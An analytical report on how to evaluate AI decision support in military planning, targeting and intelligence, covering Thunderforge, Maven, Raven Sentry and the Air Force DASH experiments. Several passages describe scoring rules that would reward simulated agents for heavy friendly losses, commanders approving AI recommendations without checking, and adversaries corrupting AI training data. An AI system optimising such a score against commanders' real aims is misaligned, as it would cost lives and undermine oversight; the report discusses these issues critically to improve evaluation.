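Thunderforge is the US military's best-known attempt to use language models in high-level planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, runs it. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) reports that the military wanted software to summarise large volumes of information, draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically, and compare their advantages and risks. In March 2025 the unit gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, with Anduril and Microsoft supplying other parts. The Indo-Pacific and European commands were to receive the software first.

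AI software can also critique plans that people have written. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* quotes an account of several AI agents that examine a plan in parallel, each from the viewpoint of a different military domain, and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed. The developers intend the agents to run the Pentagon's own simulations eventually. The Maritime Executive relays a view that the biggest gain could come from collating logistics data, which can take staffs hundreds of hours.

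Evidence that AI support produces better plans is harder to find. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises the time saved, which doesn't show whether the courses of action are ranked correctly. In another publication, Scale AI acknowledges that pilots of AI wargaming have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing.

The Pentagon has nevertheless decided to move quickly. In a January memo on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) announced Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. The department told officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI behaviour that does not fully match what people intend. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management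 and Targeting*, a department release, promises agents that scan intelligence systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds, while commanders make every decision. The release does not explain how the agents will score or rank options.

Language models can also set up a simulation without judging its outcome. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory have built GenWar, which, as NextGen Defense reports, converts plain-language instructions into detailed inputs for AFSIM, an established military simulation framework. A planner can then test an idea without a specialist programmer. But a misunderstood instruction can become an assumption in the simulation, so the planner needs to see the inputs as well as the result.

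### A ranking that flips

Simulation software can try thousands of plans in an evening, including some that nobody in the room would have suggested, whereas officers working by hand may have time for only three. It also makes the staff state its assumptions precisely. In a discussion, two majors can agree that enemy reserves will arrive "late" while one means two hours and the other means ten, but to run the simulation they have to enter a number.

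The ranking may depend heavily on that number. Suppose the neighbour has crossed the border and the division wants to retake a bridge. Plan A is a quick assault, which succeeds 70% of the time if the enemy's reserves are slow and 20% of the time if they are fast. Plan B blocks the reserves' road first and succeeds 58% of the time either way. If q is the probability that the reserves are slow, plan A's overall chance of success is

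0.70q + 0.20(1 − q) = 0.20 + 0.50q.

Plan A is better when this exceeds 0.58, which happens when q is above 0.76.

| Chance that the reserves are slow | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 58% | A |
| 80% | 60% | 58% | A |
| 76% | 58% | 58% | Tie |
| 70% | 55% | 58% | B |
| 60% | 50% | 58% | B |

An intelligence officer who estimates an 80% chance that reserves will be slow would probably struggle to explain why the estimate is not 70%, even though that difference changes the recommendation.

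Running more simulations makes the ranking look more precise but adds no information about the real reserves. With 1,000 simulated battles for each plan, chance alone would typically shift the gap between A and B by about two percentage points, as much as the gap itself when q is 80%. With 100,000 battles each, the typical shift falls to about 0.2 points.

The design by Park and colleagues could make the problem worse, because it tests friendly plans against only the most likely enemy plan. If q is 60%, slow reserves are still the more likely case, and simulating only that case would put A ahead of B by 70% to 58%, even though the overall figures are 50% for A and 58% for B. A staff can avoid this by simulating several enemy plans and reporting both the separate and combined results.

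The separate results also point to another option, which is to use a drone to locate the reserves before the assault. The commander could then choose A against slow reserves and B against fast ones. With q at 80%, the chance of success would be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 58%, or 67.6%. That is 7.6 points higher than choosing A now, whereas the two plans differ by only two points. The calculation assumes that the drone's information is correct and that waiting has no drawbacks. A system that only ranks A against B would not show this option.

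### Modelling an enemy who can choose

An enemy commander may choose how fast the reserves move, though the example treats their speed as a matter of chance. If the enemy expects a quick assault, it can move its reserves closer to the bridge, and the 80% estimate no longer applies, even if it was well founded when the staff made it. Even a staff that trusts its estimate might then prefer Plan B, because that plan doesn't depend on surprise.

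Many simulated enemies are less adaptable. The defenders in COA-GPT went to fixed positions at the river crossings and fired when someone came within range, while one aviation unit flew a set patrol. Goecks and Waytowich call for opponents with their own intentions and strategies. Corbett's prototype simplifies the friendly side too. Its squads move in standard formations and cannot send soldiers ahead to scout or call in drones or artillery, so it may undervalue plans that depend on reconnaissance.

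Alternatively, software can play the enemy more actively. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports on a contest in which US Marines and other personnel were to face an AI-controlled adversary in simulations involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Such an opponent can expose weaknesses that a scripted one would not. But it shows what a capable enemy could do, and the staff still has to judge what this particular enemy intends. Using a language model as the opponent does not solve this problem, because the model may not behave like the government it is imitating.

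Mistaken assumptions about intentions matter most before any fighting has started. One of the staff's options for responding to the column near the border was to telephone the neighbour's liaison officer. If every simulated battle begins with tanks crossing the border, that call will always score badly. The simulations leave out the possibility that the column is on an exercise, when a call would be most useful. Moving the reserve battalion will look like prudent preparation, even if in reality it would convince the neighbour that an attack was coming.

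### Aims that the score leaves out

A simulation that represents the enemy well can still recommend a bad plan if its score omits something the commander cares about. Corbett publishes the points for a mission to destroy an enemy squad, so readers can work out which outcomes the software would score higher. Destroying the squad earns 5 points, and each enemy death earns 0.45. Each friendly death subtracts 0.50, and losing the whole friendly squad subtracts 5.

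If each squad has exactly ten soldiers, and we ignore discounting and the tiny rewards for movement, an agent that kills all ten enemies and loses nine of its own soldiers earns 5 + 4.5 − 4.5, or 5 points. An agent that kills five enemies and loses nobody before time runs out earns 2.25. The scoring therefore favours the first outcome, in which only one friendly soldier survives. That may fit an order to destroy the enemy even with very heavy losses, but few commanders would accept it if they needed the squad again the next morning. The published points do not account for civilians, although the battle takes place in a village.

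COA-GPT's scoring had a similar gap. A unit gained 10 points for advancing over a bridge, and the force lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed. Sending a unit across to its destruction therefore left the score unchanged, and if the unit destroyed one enemy unit first, the score rose by 10 points.

Designers can add aims that are missing from a plan's score. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, proposes measures for language models that choose targets in simulated conflicts, including how often they strike civilian objects and how much harm to non-combatants they tolerate. Designers could use measures like these to rule out some plans or lower the scores of others. To lower a score, someone must still decide how much expected civilian harm should outweigh a ten-point gain in the chance of success. Other aims, such as keeping an ally's trust or leaving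 the enemy a way to back down, are hard to measure. If the staff leaves them out of the score, it needs to raise them separately when it briefs the commander.

### Whether explanations help a commander check

Park and colleagues want the system to justify its recommendation and show at which phase of the battle a plan gains or loses its advantage. This would help if the explanation included something the staff could test. An officer can check little in "Plan A ranks first because it offers speed and surprise", but can see which estimate to question in "Plan A ranks first if the chance of slow reserves is above 76%; the current estimate is 80%."

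An explanation written by a language model can be much less informative. The instructions for COA-GPT required every plan to include an overview explaining why it was feasible, acceptable and suitable. The model wrote this overview before the simulation had run, and had to make the same case for a poor plan as for a good one. The overview could help a commander understand the idea behind a plan, but it was not evidence that the plan would work. It also might not reveal an omission, the most common failure that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found, because a model that has overlooked a constraint is unlikely to mention it when explaining its plan.

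With reinforcement learning, staff can replay the simulated battle to see what the agent did, though the replay may not show why it chose one route over another. They can learn more by changing one assumption at a time and rerunning the simulation. If the recommended course of action still works with faster reserves, worse weather and a missing bridge, they have some reason to rely on it, within the limits of the simulator. To judge this, staff need a display that shows a range of outcomes, but Corbett notes that the Army's command systems lack an effective way to visualise uncertainty.

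Braga and colleagues suggest measuring how many recommendations come with a complete chain of evidence, how long people take to approve recommendations and how often they overrule them. If commanders approve nearly everything within seconds, the recommendations may be excellent, or the commanders may have stopped checking them. To find out which, an evaluator could include some deliberately flawed plans and count how many the commanders reject.

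## Accuracy tests of recognition, forecasting and intelligence analysis

The most direct way to judge part of an AI decision support system is to give it cases with known answers and count its mistakes. The percentage means little unless the reader knows what the testers counted, how many cases they used, and how well a person or a simple rule would have done on the same cases. Published figures for military systems usually leave out at least one of these.

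### Recognising objects

The best-known accuracy figures for a military AI system come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Air Force Times reported that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army rapid-deployment formation. The corps had used Maven in live-fire exercises, so its analysts may not be typical.

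Both accounts count "objects" without separating the kinds of error. If Maven fails to identify 40 tanks out of 100, it may have overlooked them or labelled them as lorries. Staff can at least check the report of a mislabelled tank, but an overlooked tank produces no report. The figures also leave out false alarms. Two programs could each identify 60 tanks out of 100, while one also reports 5 lorries as tanks and the other reports 600 lorries as tanks. About 92% of the first program's tank reports would be right, compared with about 9% of the second's.

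Neither account gives the number of objects tested. If there were 50, the 95% margin of error would put Maven's true rate between about 46% and 74%, and the analysts' between about 74% and 94%. With 1,000 objects, the margins would shrink to two or three percentage points, and chance could not plausibly explain the analysts' lead.

Accounts also differ on which conditions reduce accuracy. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) links the fall below 30% to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, and lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as further problems. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that it did worse elsewhere. Both could be true, since a model trained on dry desert may fail there after a storm. An officer watching a snowy border road can't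 tell from these figures whether to expect accuracy of 60%, 30% or lower.

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book on Maven by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, recounts the system's first use, by special operations forces in Somalia. The operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later got some help from it, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Comparing this older figure with the 2024 one doesn't show how much Maven improved, because the older figure is the share of detections that were wrong, whereas the 2024 figure appears to be the share of objects that Maven identified correctly.

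A program that is less accurate than the analysts can still help them if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an analyst recognises 84 tanks out of 100, Maven recognises 60, and their failures are independent. Both then miss about 6 tanks (0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4%), so together they recognise about 94. If Maven recognises only tanks that the analyst also recognises, the total stays at 84. Kraus describes a live US raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

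A system can detect a vehicle that people missed without establishing who is inside, and an object-recognition test would still score the detection as correct. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes such a detection by Maven during the 2019 raid in Syria against the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. US forces attacked the vehicle, which human observers had overlooked, and killed two men. The survivor said that all three were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm.

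How much detail a commander needs also depends on who else is nearby. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson relays an argument that in war at sea, an algorithm may be good enough even if it can only tell that something is there, not which ship it is, provided civilian ships have had time to leave the area. The argument concerns autonomous weapons, but it applies to warnings too, so a detector that is adequate over empty ocean could be dangerous over a town.

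An experimental US Air Force targeting program did much worse than Maven. According to Air Force Times, Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that the program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed its errors on training with the wrong data.

These figures are dated, because the 2021 program and the Maven models that Bloomberg reported on predate the current generation of AI. Later official statements about Maven focus on other measures. Defense One (2025) reports that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80%. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed NGA, the agency that runs Maven's image analysis, credited this partly to continuing work on the models. The shorter delay does not show how accurate the models are, and in March 2026 Air Force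 Times was still quoting the percentages from 2024.

A single accuracy figure for Maven would be hard to interpret because Maven consists of many models. GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* quotes Whitworth as saying that NGA can tailor models to different situations. The models can also change quickly. In the interview with Bateman, Manson says Maven's algorithms were poorly adapted to snow, tanks and Ukraine when Russia invaded in February 2022. American staff gathered more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight on the long line of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. The algorithms then began to find things, though Manson gives no before-and-after percentages.

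NGA now has a formal process for accrediting models. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes its criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, and a standard "model card" for recording information about each model. The agency had accredited two models when the article was published, one of them from Maven. Accreditation shows that a model met the agency's criteria, but to judge a label on a particular road, a user would also need the model's hit rate, false-alarm rate and test conditions.

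Companies sometimes advertise how much data they hold, but this doesn't show how accurate their software is. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that offered its services to Ukraine, claims to have 10 billion images, including 2 billion from Russian social media, but Wood and colleagues note that its overall reliability is unclear. A larger collection is more likely to include the right person and also includes more strangers who look similar. If software wrongly matched a face to one image in a million, a search through 2 billion images would produce 2,000 false matches.

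### Predicting attacks in Afghanistan

Forecasting is harder to score than recognition because the outcome isn't known yet when the system produces its output. Raven Sentry, an American and NATO project in Afghanistan, is one of the few military forecasting efforts with a detailed public account. That account, *Raven Sentry* (Spahr, 2024), is by a participant who was chief of staff of the coalition's intelligence directorate while the team developed the system.

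As coalition troops withdrew from Afghanistan in 2019 and 2020, the intelligence staff had fewer informants, surveillance aircraft and analysts. They wanted at least 48 hours' warning of insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. Analysts identified past attacks from press reports, then searched commercial satellite images and social media posts from the several weeks before each one for activity around mosques, known meeting places and insurgent routes. They had noticed that some attacks repeated those against Soviet forces in the 1980s, at the same location and time of year and with the same weapons.

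The team trained the model on three unclassified databases of historical attacks and set it to monitor 17 commercial data sources. Unusual movement along an old infiltration route could raise the estimated risk, as could a political gathering that might attract an attack. The model also adjusted for background conditions, since attacks were more likely when the temperature was above 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4°C), the moon was less than 30% lit and it was not raining. The risk usually crossed the warning threshold only when several anomalies occurred together.

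A warning specified a government centre and a period of increased risk, such as the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July in Spahr's example. The system also highlighted the one-kilometre square where it had detected unusual activity and used similar past attacks to estimate casualties, for instance 41 deaths with a 95% confidence interval of 27 to 55.

In October 2020, analysts determined that Raven Sentry had reached about 70% accuracy. Spahr does not specify whether 70% of warnings preceded an attack or the system warned of 70% of attacks. He also reports that in testing the model responded to more than 41 insurgent attacks in five historically violent provinces, usually more than 48 hours ahead. These cases show that the system could give early warning, but judging its reliability would also require the number of attacks it missed and the number of warnings that no attack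 followed.

The missing comparison matters even more in violent provinces, where anyone who predicts an attack will often be right. Suppose attacks on a centre happen at random, on average once every d days. The chance of at least one in a 12-day window is

1 − e^(−12/d).

| Average time between attacks | Chance of at least one in 12 days |
|---|---|
| 5 days | 91% |
| 10 days | 70% |
| 30 days | 33% |
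| 100 days | 11% |

For a centre attacked every ten days, an officer who issued a permanent warning would therefore be right 70% of the time without any AI. A system with the same accuracy would be extraordinary for a centre attacked every hundred days. Spahr does not give the attack rates or say how accurate a simple rule would have been, so Raven Sentry's 70% could lie anywhere between these cases.

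The team deliberately accepted some false alarms. Spahr compares the system to cancer screening, which tolerates false positives to avoid missing real cases. Analysts treated its output as raw reporting and checked it against other intelligence, including classified imagery and intercepted signals. This design is sensible when a warning leads to further checks, but the number of false alarms still determines whether analysts have time to make them. Catching 41 attacks with 20 false alarms would be an excellent result, but 2,000 false alarms would be more than a shrinking staff could handle.

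Acting on a forecast can also distort its measured accuracy. Raven Sentry helped operators decide where to send surveillance and strike aircraft. If insurgents saw the aircraft and abandoned their plan, a correct warning would look like a false alarm. Extra surveillance could also reveal small incidents that would otherwise have been missed, making the forecasts look more accurate. To separate these effects, the staff would have had to withhold some warnings, which few commanders would agree to in a war. The experiment ended when the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021.

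### Conflict forecasts and human forecasters

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in armed conflict for countries and smaller areas. Such systems have to be more accurate than the simple rule that next month will resemble this month.

The no-change rule is hard to beat because wars tend to continue. In a hypothetical set of 100 districts, ten are violent. The next month, nine of the ten remain violent, one becomes calm, and fighting breaks out in one that was quiet. The rule gets 98 districts right but misses the only new outbreak. A model that makes the same forecasts but also flags five quiet districts, including the one where fighting starts, gets only 95 right. Warning staff would probably prefer the model, because they already know where the existing wars are. When the Uppsala and Oslo researchers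 organised a forecasting competition on Africa in 2020, they therefore asked for forecasts of changes in the number of deaths.

Language models can forecast from text, without a database of past attacks. Researchers often use the Brier score to compare their forecasts with people's. For a yes-or-no event, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, but this is a weak baseline for rare events. If border incidents occur in one week out of ten, someone who forecasts 10% every week scores 0.09 on average without knowing anything about the particular week.

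The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests forecasts of events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data. In results published in October 2025, superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, were still ahead of the best language model, but the gap was narrowing. The models in that comparison are now more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to whether superforecasters are still ahead. The questions also concern public events and draw on public data, so a high score does not show that a model can judge from two intercepts and a blurred photograph whether a military column will cross a border.

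### Reading and judging intelligence

A computer can mark the answers in tests of recognition and forecasting. Intelligence assessments are harder to mark, because every sentence may be accurate while the assessment leaves out the fact the commander most needs. Most failures in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' test on fictional crises were omissions of this kind.

Many tests avoid the difficulty by using simpler tasks. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that analysts rarely receive their work as multiple-choice questions. They also criticise scores that reward a model for using the same words as a reference answer. If the reference is "the column crossed the northern bridge before dawn", a model could score well with "the column never crossed the northern bridge before dawn", which repeats every word but reverses the meaning.

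Chen and colleagues built an expert-annotated test from reports about cyberattacks. It covers three stages of an analyst's work and measures practical usefulness. After finding limitations in current models, they designed a system that checks against outside databases of established facts and lets experts correct it repeatedly. Cyberattack reporting is close to military intelligence, but its databases of known malicious software have no real equivalent for an enemy general's intentions, so a military version of the system would rely more on its experts.

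GeopoliticalQA, the test of document search by Solopova and colleagues, comes closer to military subjects. It contains 5,525 pairs of questions and answers, or about 13 for each report. Questions about the same report share its subject and style, so the test is less varied than 5,525 unrelated questions would be. Solopova and colleagues also examined whether fairly small language models could write good questions and answers, and compared grading by several models with the judgement of human experts. The comparison matters because a grading model may miss the same things as the model it grades.

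In a test of this design, the correct answer is whatever the report supports. Such a test can show whether a model invents material or misreads a passage, but not whether it would detect errors in the report itself. To test whether a model can assess the reliability of its sources, researchers would have to plant false reports among true ones and check whether the model gave the false ones less weight, including when a false report was the best written.

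Weighing rival explanations requires a different test. Suppose the staff gives odds of 1 to 9 that the column near the border is preparing to attack rather than exercising. Night movement is about equally common before attacks and during exercises, so it should leave the odds unchanged. But suppose field hospitals move forward before 60% of attacks and during only 5% of exercises. Seeing one move forward should multiply the odds by 12, making them 12 to 9, or a 57% chance of attack. A model could write a persuasive summary listing six facts that fit an attack even though all six fit an exercise equally well. A good test would include both evidence that should change the odds and evidence that shouldn't, and measure how far the model's probability moved after each piece.

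Published scores on this kind of judgement would be most useful alongside the scores of analysts given the same documents and amount of time. A model that finds 62% of what experts want, as the best one in the crisis test did, might greatly help an exhausted night shift that finds 40% but be a liability in a headquarters whose staff finds 90%.

### Adversaries, secret sources and human teams

Unlike the objects in a test set, an enemy reacts to the software. Spahr recalls that Iraqi insurgents burned tyres in the streets to degrade the optics of US aircraft, and expects future adversaries to trick AI systems and corrupt their data. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is a manufacturer's estimate for weapons, but decision-support software faces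 the same recognition problem. If insurgents had learned that Raven Sentry associated attacks with dark nights and particular routes, they could have waited for a brighter moon or sent people along those routes as a distraction.

Because of secrecy, public tests of language models use published reports, which somebody has already checked and edited, while a headquarters also receives intercepted fragments, rumours and contradictory messages from units under fire. Yet a useful system does not always need secret data. The Raven Sentry team briefly tried a classified database, but found that moving the information to an unclassified network took too long. It otherwise used only unclassified sources, so that engineers without security clearances could work on the model and the coalition could share its findings with Afghan partners. Spahr reports that the system performed well without the classified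 database, so there is some reason to take tests on public data seriously for similar tasks.

Software can make analysts more or less accurate depending on when they accept its answers, so even a perfect measurement of the software alone would leave their performance uncertain. In the 2024 figures, Maven recognised 60% of objects and an analyst 84%. If the analyst accepts every answer from Maven, the pair scores 60%. If the analyst ignores Maven, the pair scores 84%. If their errors are independent and the analyst always knows which of two conflicting answers is right, the pair scores about 94%.

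## Military exercises comparing staffs with and without AI

A military exercise can show how a staff performs when it uses AI software under pressure, while accuracy tests usually score the software by itself. Exercises also have one advantage over wars as a source of evidence, which is that the organisers know where every target is and can count the mistakes. Two American programmes, one in the Army and one in the Air Force, have published results, both with far more about speed than about mistakes.

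### From an inflatable tank to a cell of 20

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, soldiers and software developers practised the whole targeting process together, from finding and identifying possible targets to filtering out unlawful ones and firing at practice targets.

The first trial took place in August 2020, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that it did not go especially well. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that an algorithm searched commercial satellite images and found an inflatable tank in the open on the corps' own base, which a Marine missile system then struck. Passing the target digitally to the Marines took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, later said that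 the same step took less than a minute. This was a large improvement in communications, not in target recognition.

The best-known claim about Maven, from Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), is that the corps matched the performance of the US targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, using about 20 people where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The study aimed to explain how the corps built the system, and it does not define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or something else. The date of the result is also uncertain, because Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put it in 2022, while *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, places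 it in the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

The comparison is between staff sizes in an exercise and in a war. The cell in Iraq supported an invasion across a wide area, against an enemy who could hide and shoot back. A wartime cell works around the clock, which takes at least three shifts, and Probasco does not say whether the 20 people were one shift or all of them. Satellites and military networks also improved a great deal in the two decades between the war and the exercise, regardless of AI.

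Most of the saving could come from putting the data in one place. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that applied to the cell in Iraq, software that did all the gathering would cut the work of 2,000 people to that of 60, even if it couldn't recognise objects such as tanks. Cukor was speaking loosely, so this calculation is only rough.

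The staff numbers also don't measure how accurately the 20 people identified targets. There is some reason to question their accuracy, since Maven was less accurate than the corps' own analysts in the 2024 Pentagon figures. The exercises did help the corps find faults. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and that developers, who worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, improved it. Probasco does not say how far accuracy fell or how much of it the developers restored.

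### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more about its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, programmers have about two weeks in Las Vegas to build software for one part of the job done by air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a battle. The Air Force does not name the companies that take part.

Four companies and a team of military programmers built the tools for the first sprint, in April 2025. American and Canadian battle managers ran a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The second sprint, in July, had six companies and one military team (U.S. Department of War, 2025, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*).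 British operators joined for the third, in September (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). A larger experiment in May 2026, called MASH, linked the three earlier tasks. All the results below come from the Air Force or its officers.

| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted, from attack to rescue | Times not given | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people |
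| July 2025 | Choose a weapon for an identified target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with people; one tool about 70% valid |
| September 2025 | Build a full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |
| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking, by one captain's estimate | 5 or 6 taskings in that time | Not given |

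The battle managers in April used the software in their second run, so practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

Estimates of the speed-up in July vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). According to the figures in the table, which come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, the software was 120 times faster at producing a list of options. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives a figure of 400 times, based on the time taken per option. By any of these estimates, there is almost no wait for a first draft, and most of the remaining work is checking it.

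Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking each solution for one second would take a person at least 100 minutes. The tools ranked their solutions, so an operator would look at only the first few. The Air Force has not published the share of these top-ranked solutions that are valid, which matters much more than the average across all 6,000.

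### Plans that looked sound

A few days after the official release on the July sprint, Claude told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud. An officer who checked the aircraft, the weapon and the target but not the weather would miss the flaw. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to account for such factors.

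His account and the official one can both be true, since people working without software also produce plans that would fail. But "on par with people" may be a low standard, because fewer than half of the people's plans passed in the harder September scenario.

The tools may be most useful where their users are least able to check them. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers in July, told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. He also said that he lacked the training to fully use the other services' systems. Software that suggests a satellite gives him another option, but he would have difficulty noticing if it suggested the wrong one. Captain Steven Mohan, another participant, said that the tools sometimes failed to recognise a message.

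### Interpreting 97% against 48%

The September result shows a large lead for AI, but the Air Force compared the best tool with people in general, and Henley gives no scores for the other tools or for the best human crew. Picking the top scorer after the test tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose seven tools were equally good, with 70% of their plans viable in the long run, and evaluators scored 20 plans from each. Luck alone would lift the top score to about 83% on average. Luck of this kind probably can't explain a gap of 49 points, but outsiders can't calculate the margin of error without knowing the number of plans.

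Ohlund gave more reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One enlisted airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual data and networks.

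People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of documents and spreadsheets, and the people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had prepared by cleaning up every spreadsheet and translating the written passages into a form its software could use. The experiment therefore compared well-prepared software with people facing an unfamiliar problem. It suggests that such software could help a great deal when a problem is new, reference data is plentiful and time is very short. It is weaker evidence about experienced planners doing familiar work.

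The Air Force itself judged the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense explains what "viable and tactically valid" required, or whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. Evaluators who knew might have rated those plans more harshly or more leniently. Hiding the source would have easily removed this doubt.

The September simulation also did not fully model weather, the factor missing from Claude's example. Staff introduced the effects of weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the tools could keep infrared weapons away from cloud. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant outputs, but a plan can fail even if all the aircraft and weapons in it are real.

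The time of under a minute covers the draft alone. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If a crew spent five minutes repairing a draft, it would finish in about a third of the usual 19 minutes. That would be a substantial speedup, though much smaller than the one for the draft alone. Ohlund also said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

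Later experiments have added less evidence. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose estimate in the table compares his team's work with the tool to its work a week earlier. The team had gained a week's practice in between, and Henley does not report how many of the taskings were correct. The operators were also evaluating tools that they were helping developers to improve. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way and spoke only of "initial trends". Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that researchers collected measurements on each trial in the DASH sprint of July 2026, but gives no times, numbers of options or viability rates.

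### Allied and Chinese trials

America's allies have mostly taken part in American trials. Canadians joined two of the DASH sprints and Britons one, but the published results do not separate them from the Americans. Four allied countries observed MASH, and members of NATO joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. NATO bought its own version of Maven in spring 2025, according to Kraus. The purchase is evidence of confidence in the system, but it is not a measured result.

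Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention that China has experimented with decision support for both strategy and tactics. They do not describe a task, a comparison group or a score, so their account cannot be compared with the DASH figures.

### What exercises leave out

Exercises, like planning simulations, often use an enemy who adapts less than a real one would. Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who helped run the July 2025 sprint, described its scenario as a generic contest between red and blue, in which aircraft cross to the enemy's side, attack and leave. A year later Ohlund said the programme was moving beyond "simple, reactive scenarios" towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The programme has not yet published results from those harder problems, so the best figures come from easier ones.

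CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. The September tools weighed fuel, timing and routes, which software can calculate well if the inputs are right. No DASH task tested predictions about people, such as whether a neighbouring country intends to send its tanks across the border. The July sprint started from a target that somebody had already identified.

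Exercise data are usually tidier than the reports that reach a headquarters in wartime, when the enemy damages some of the information. Even so, some companies at DASH struggled to combine the sources that the Air Force had assembled for them in advance. The software's developers often sat next to the operators at DASH and corrected the code between runs, but in a war they may be thousands of kilometres away.

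The organisers also want the technology to succeed. Cogbill recalled that General Michael Kurilla, the corps' commander in 2020, told his staff he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps". Companies taking part in DASH hope to sell software, and the Air Force uses the sprints to write requirements for future purchases. These interests affect which figures they publish, such as the best tool's score instead of the average, though they don't make the figures false. Good findings may also not be widely shared. CSIS cites a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, which found limited awareness within the Pentagon of lessons from its experiments.

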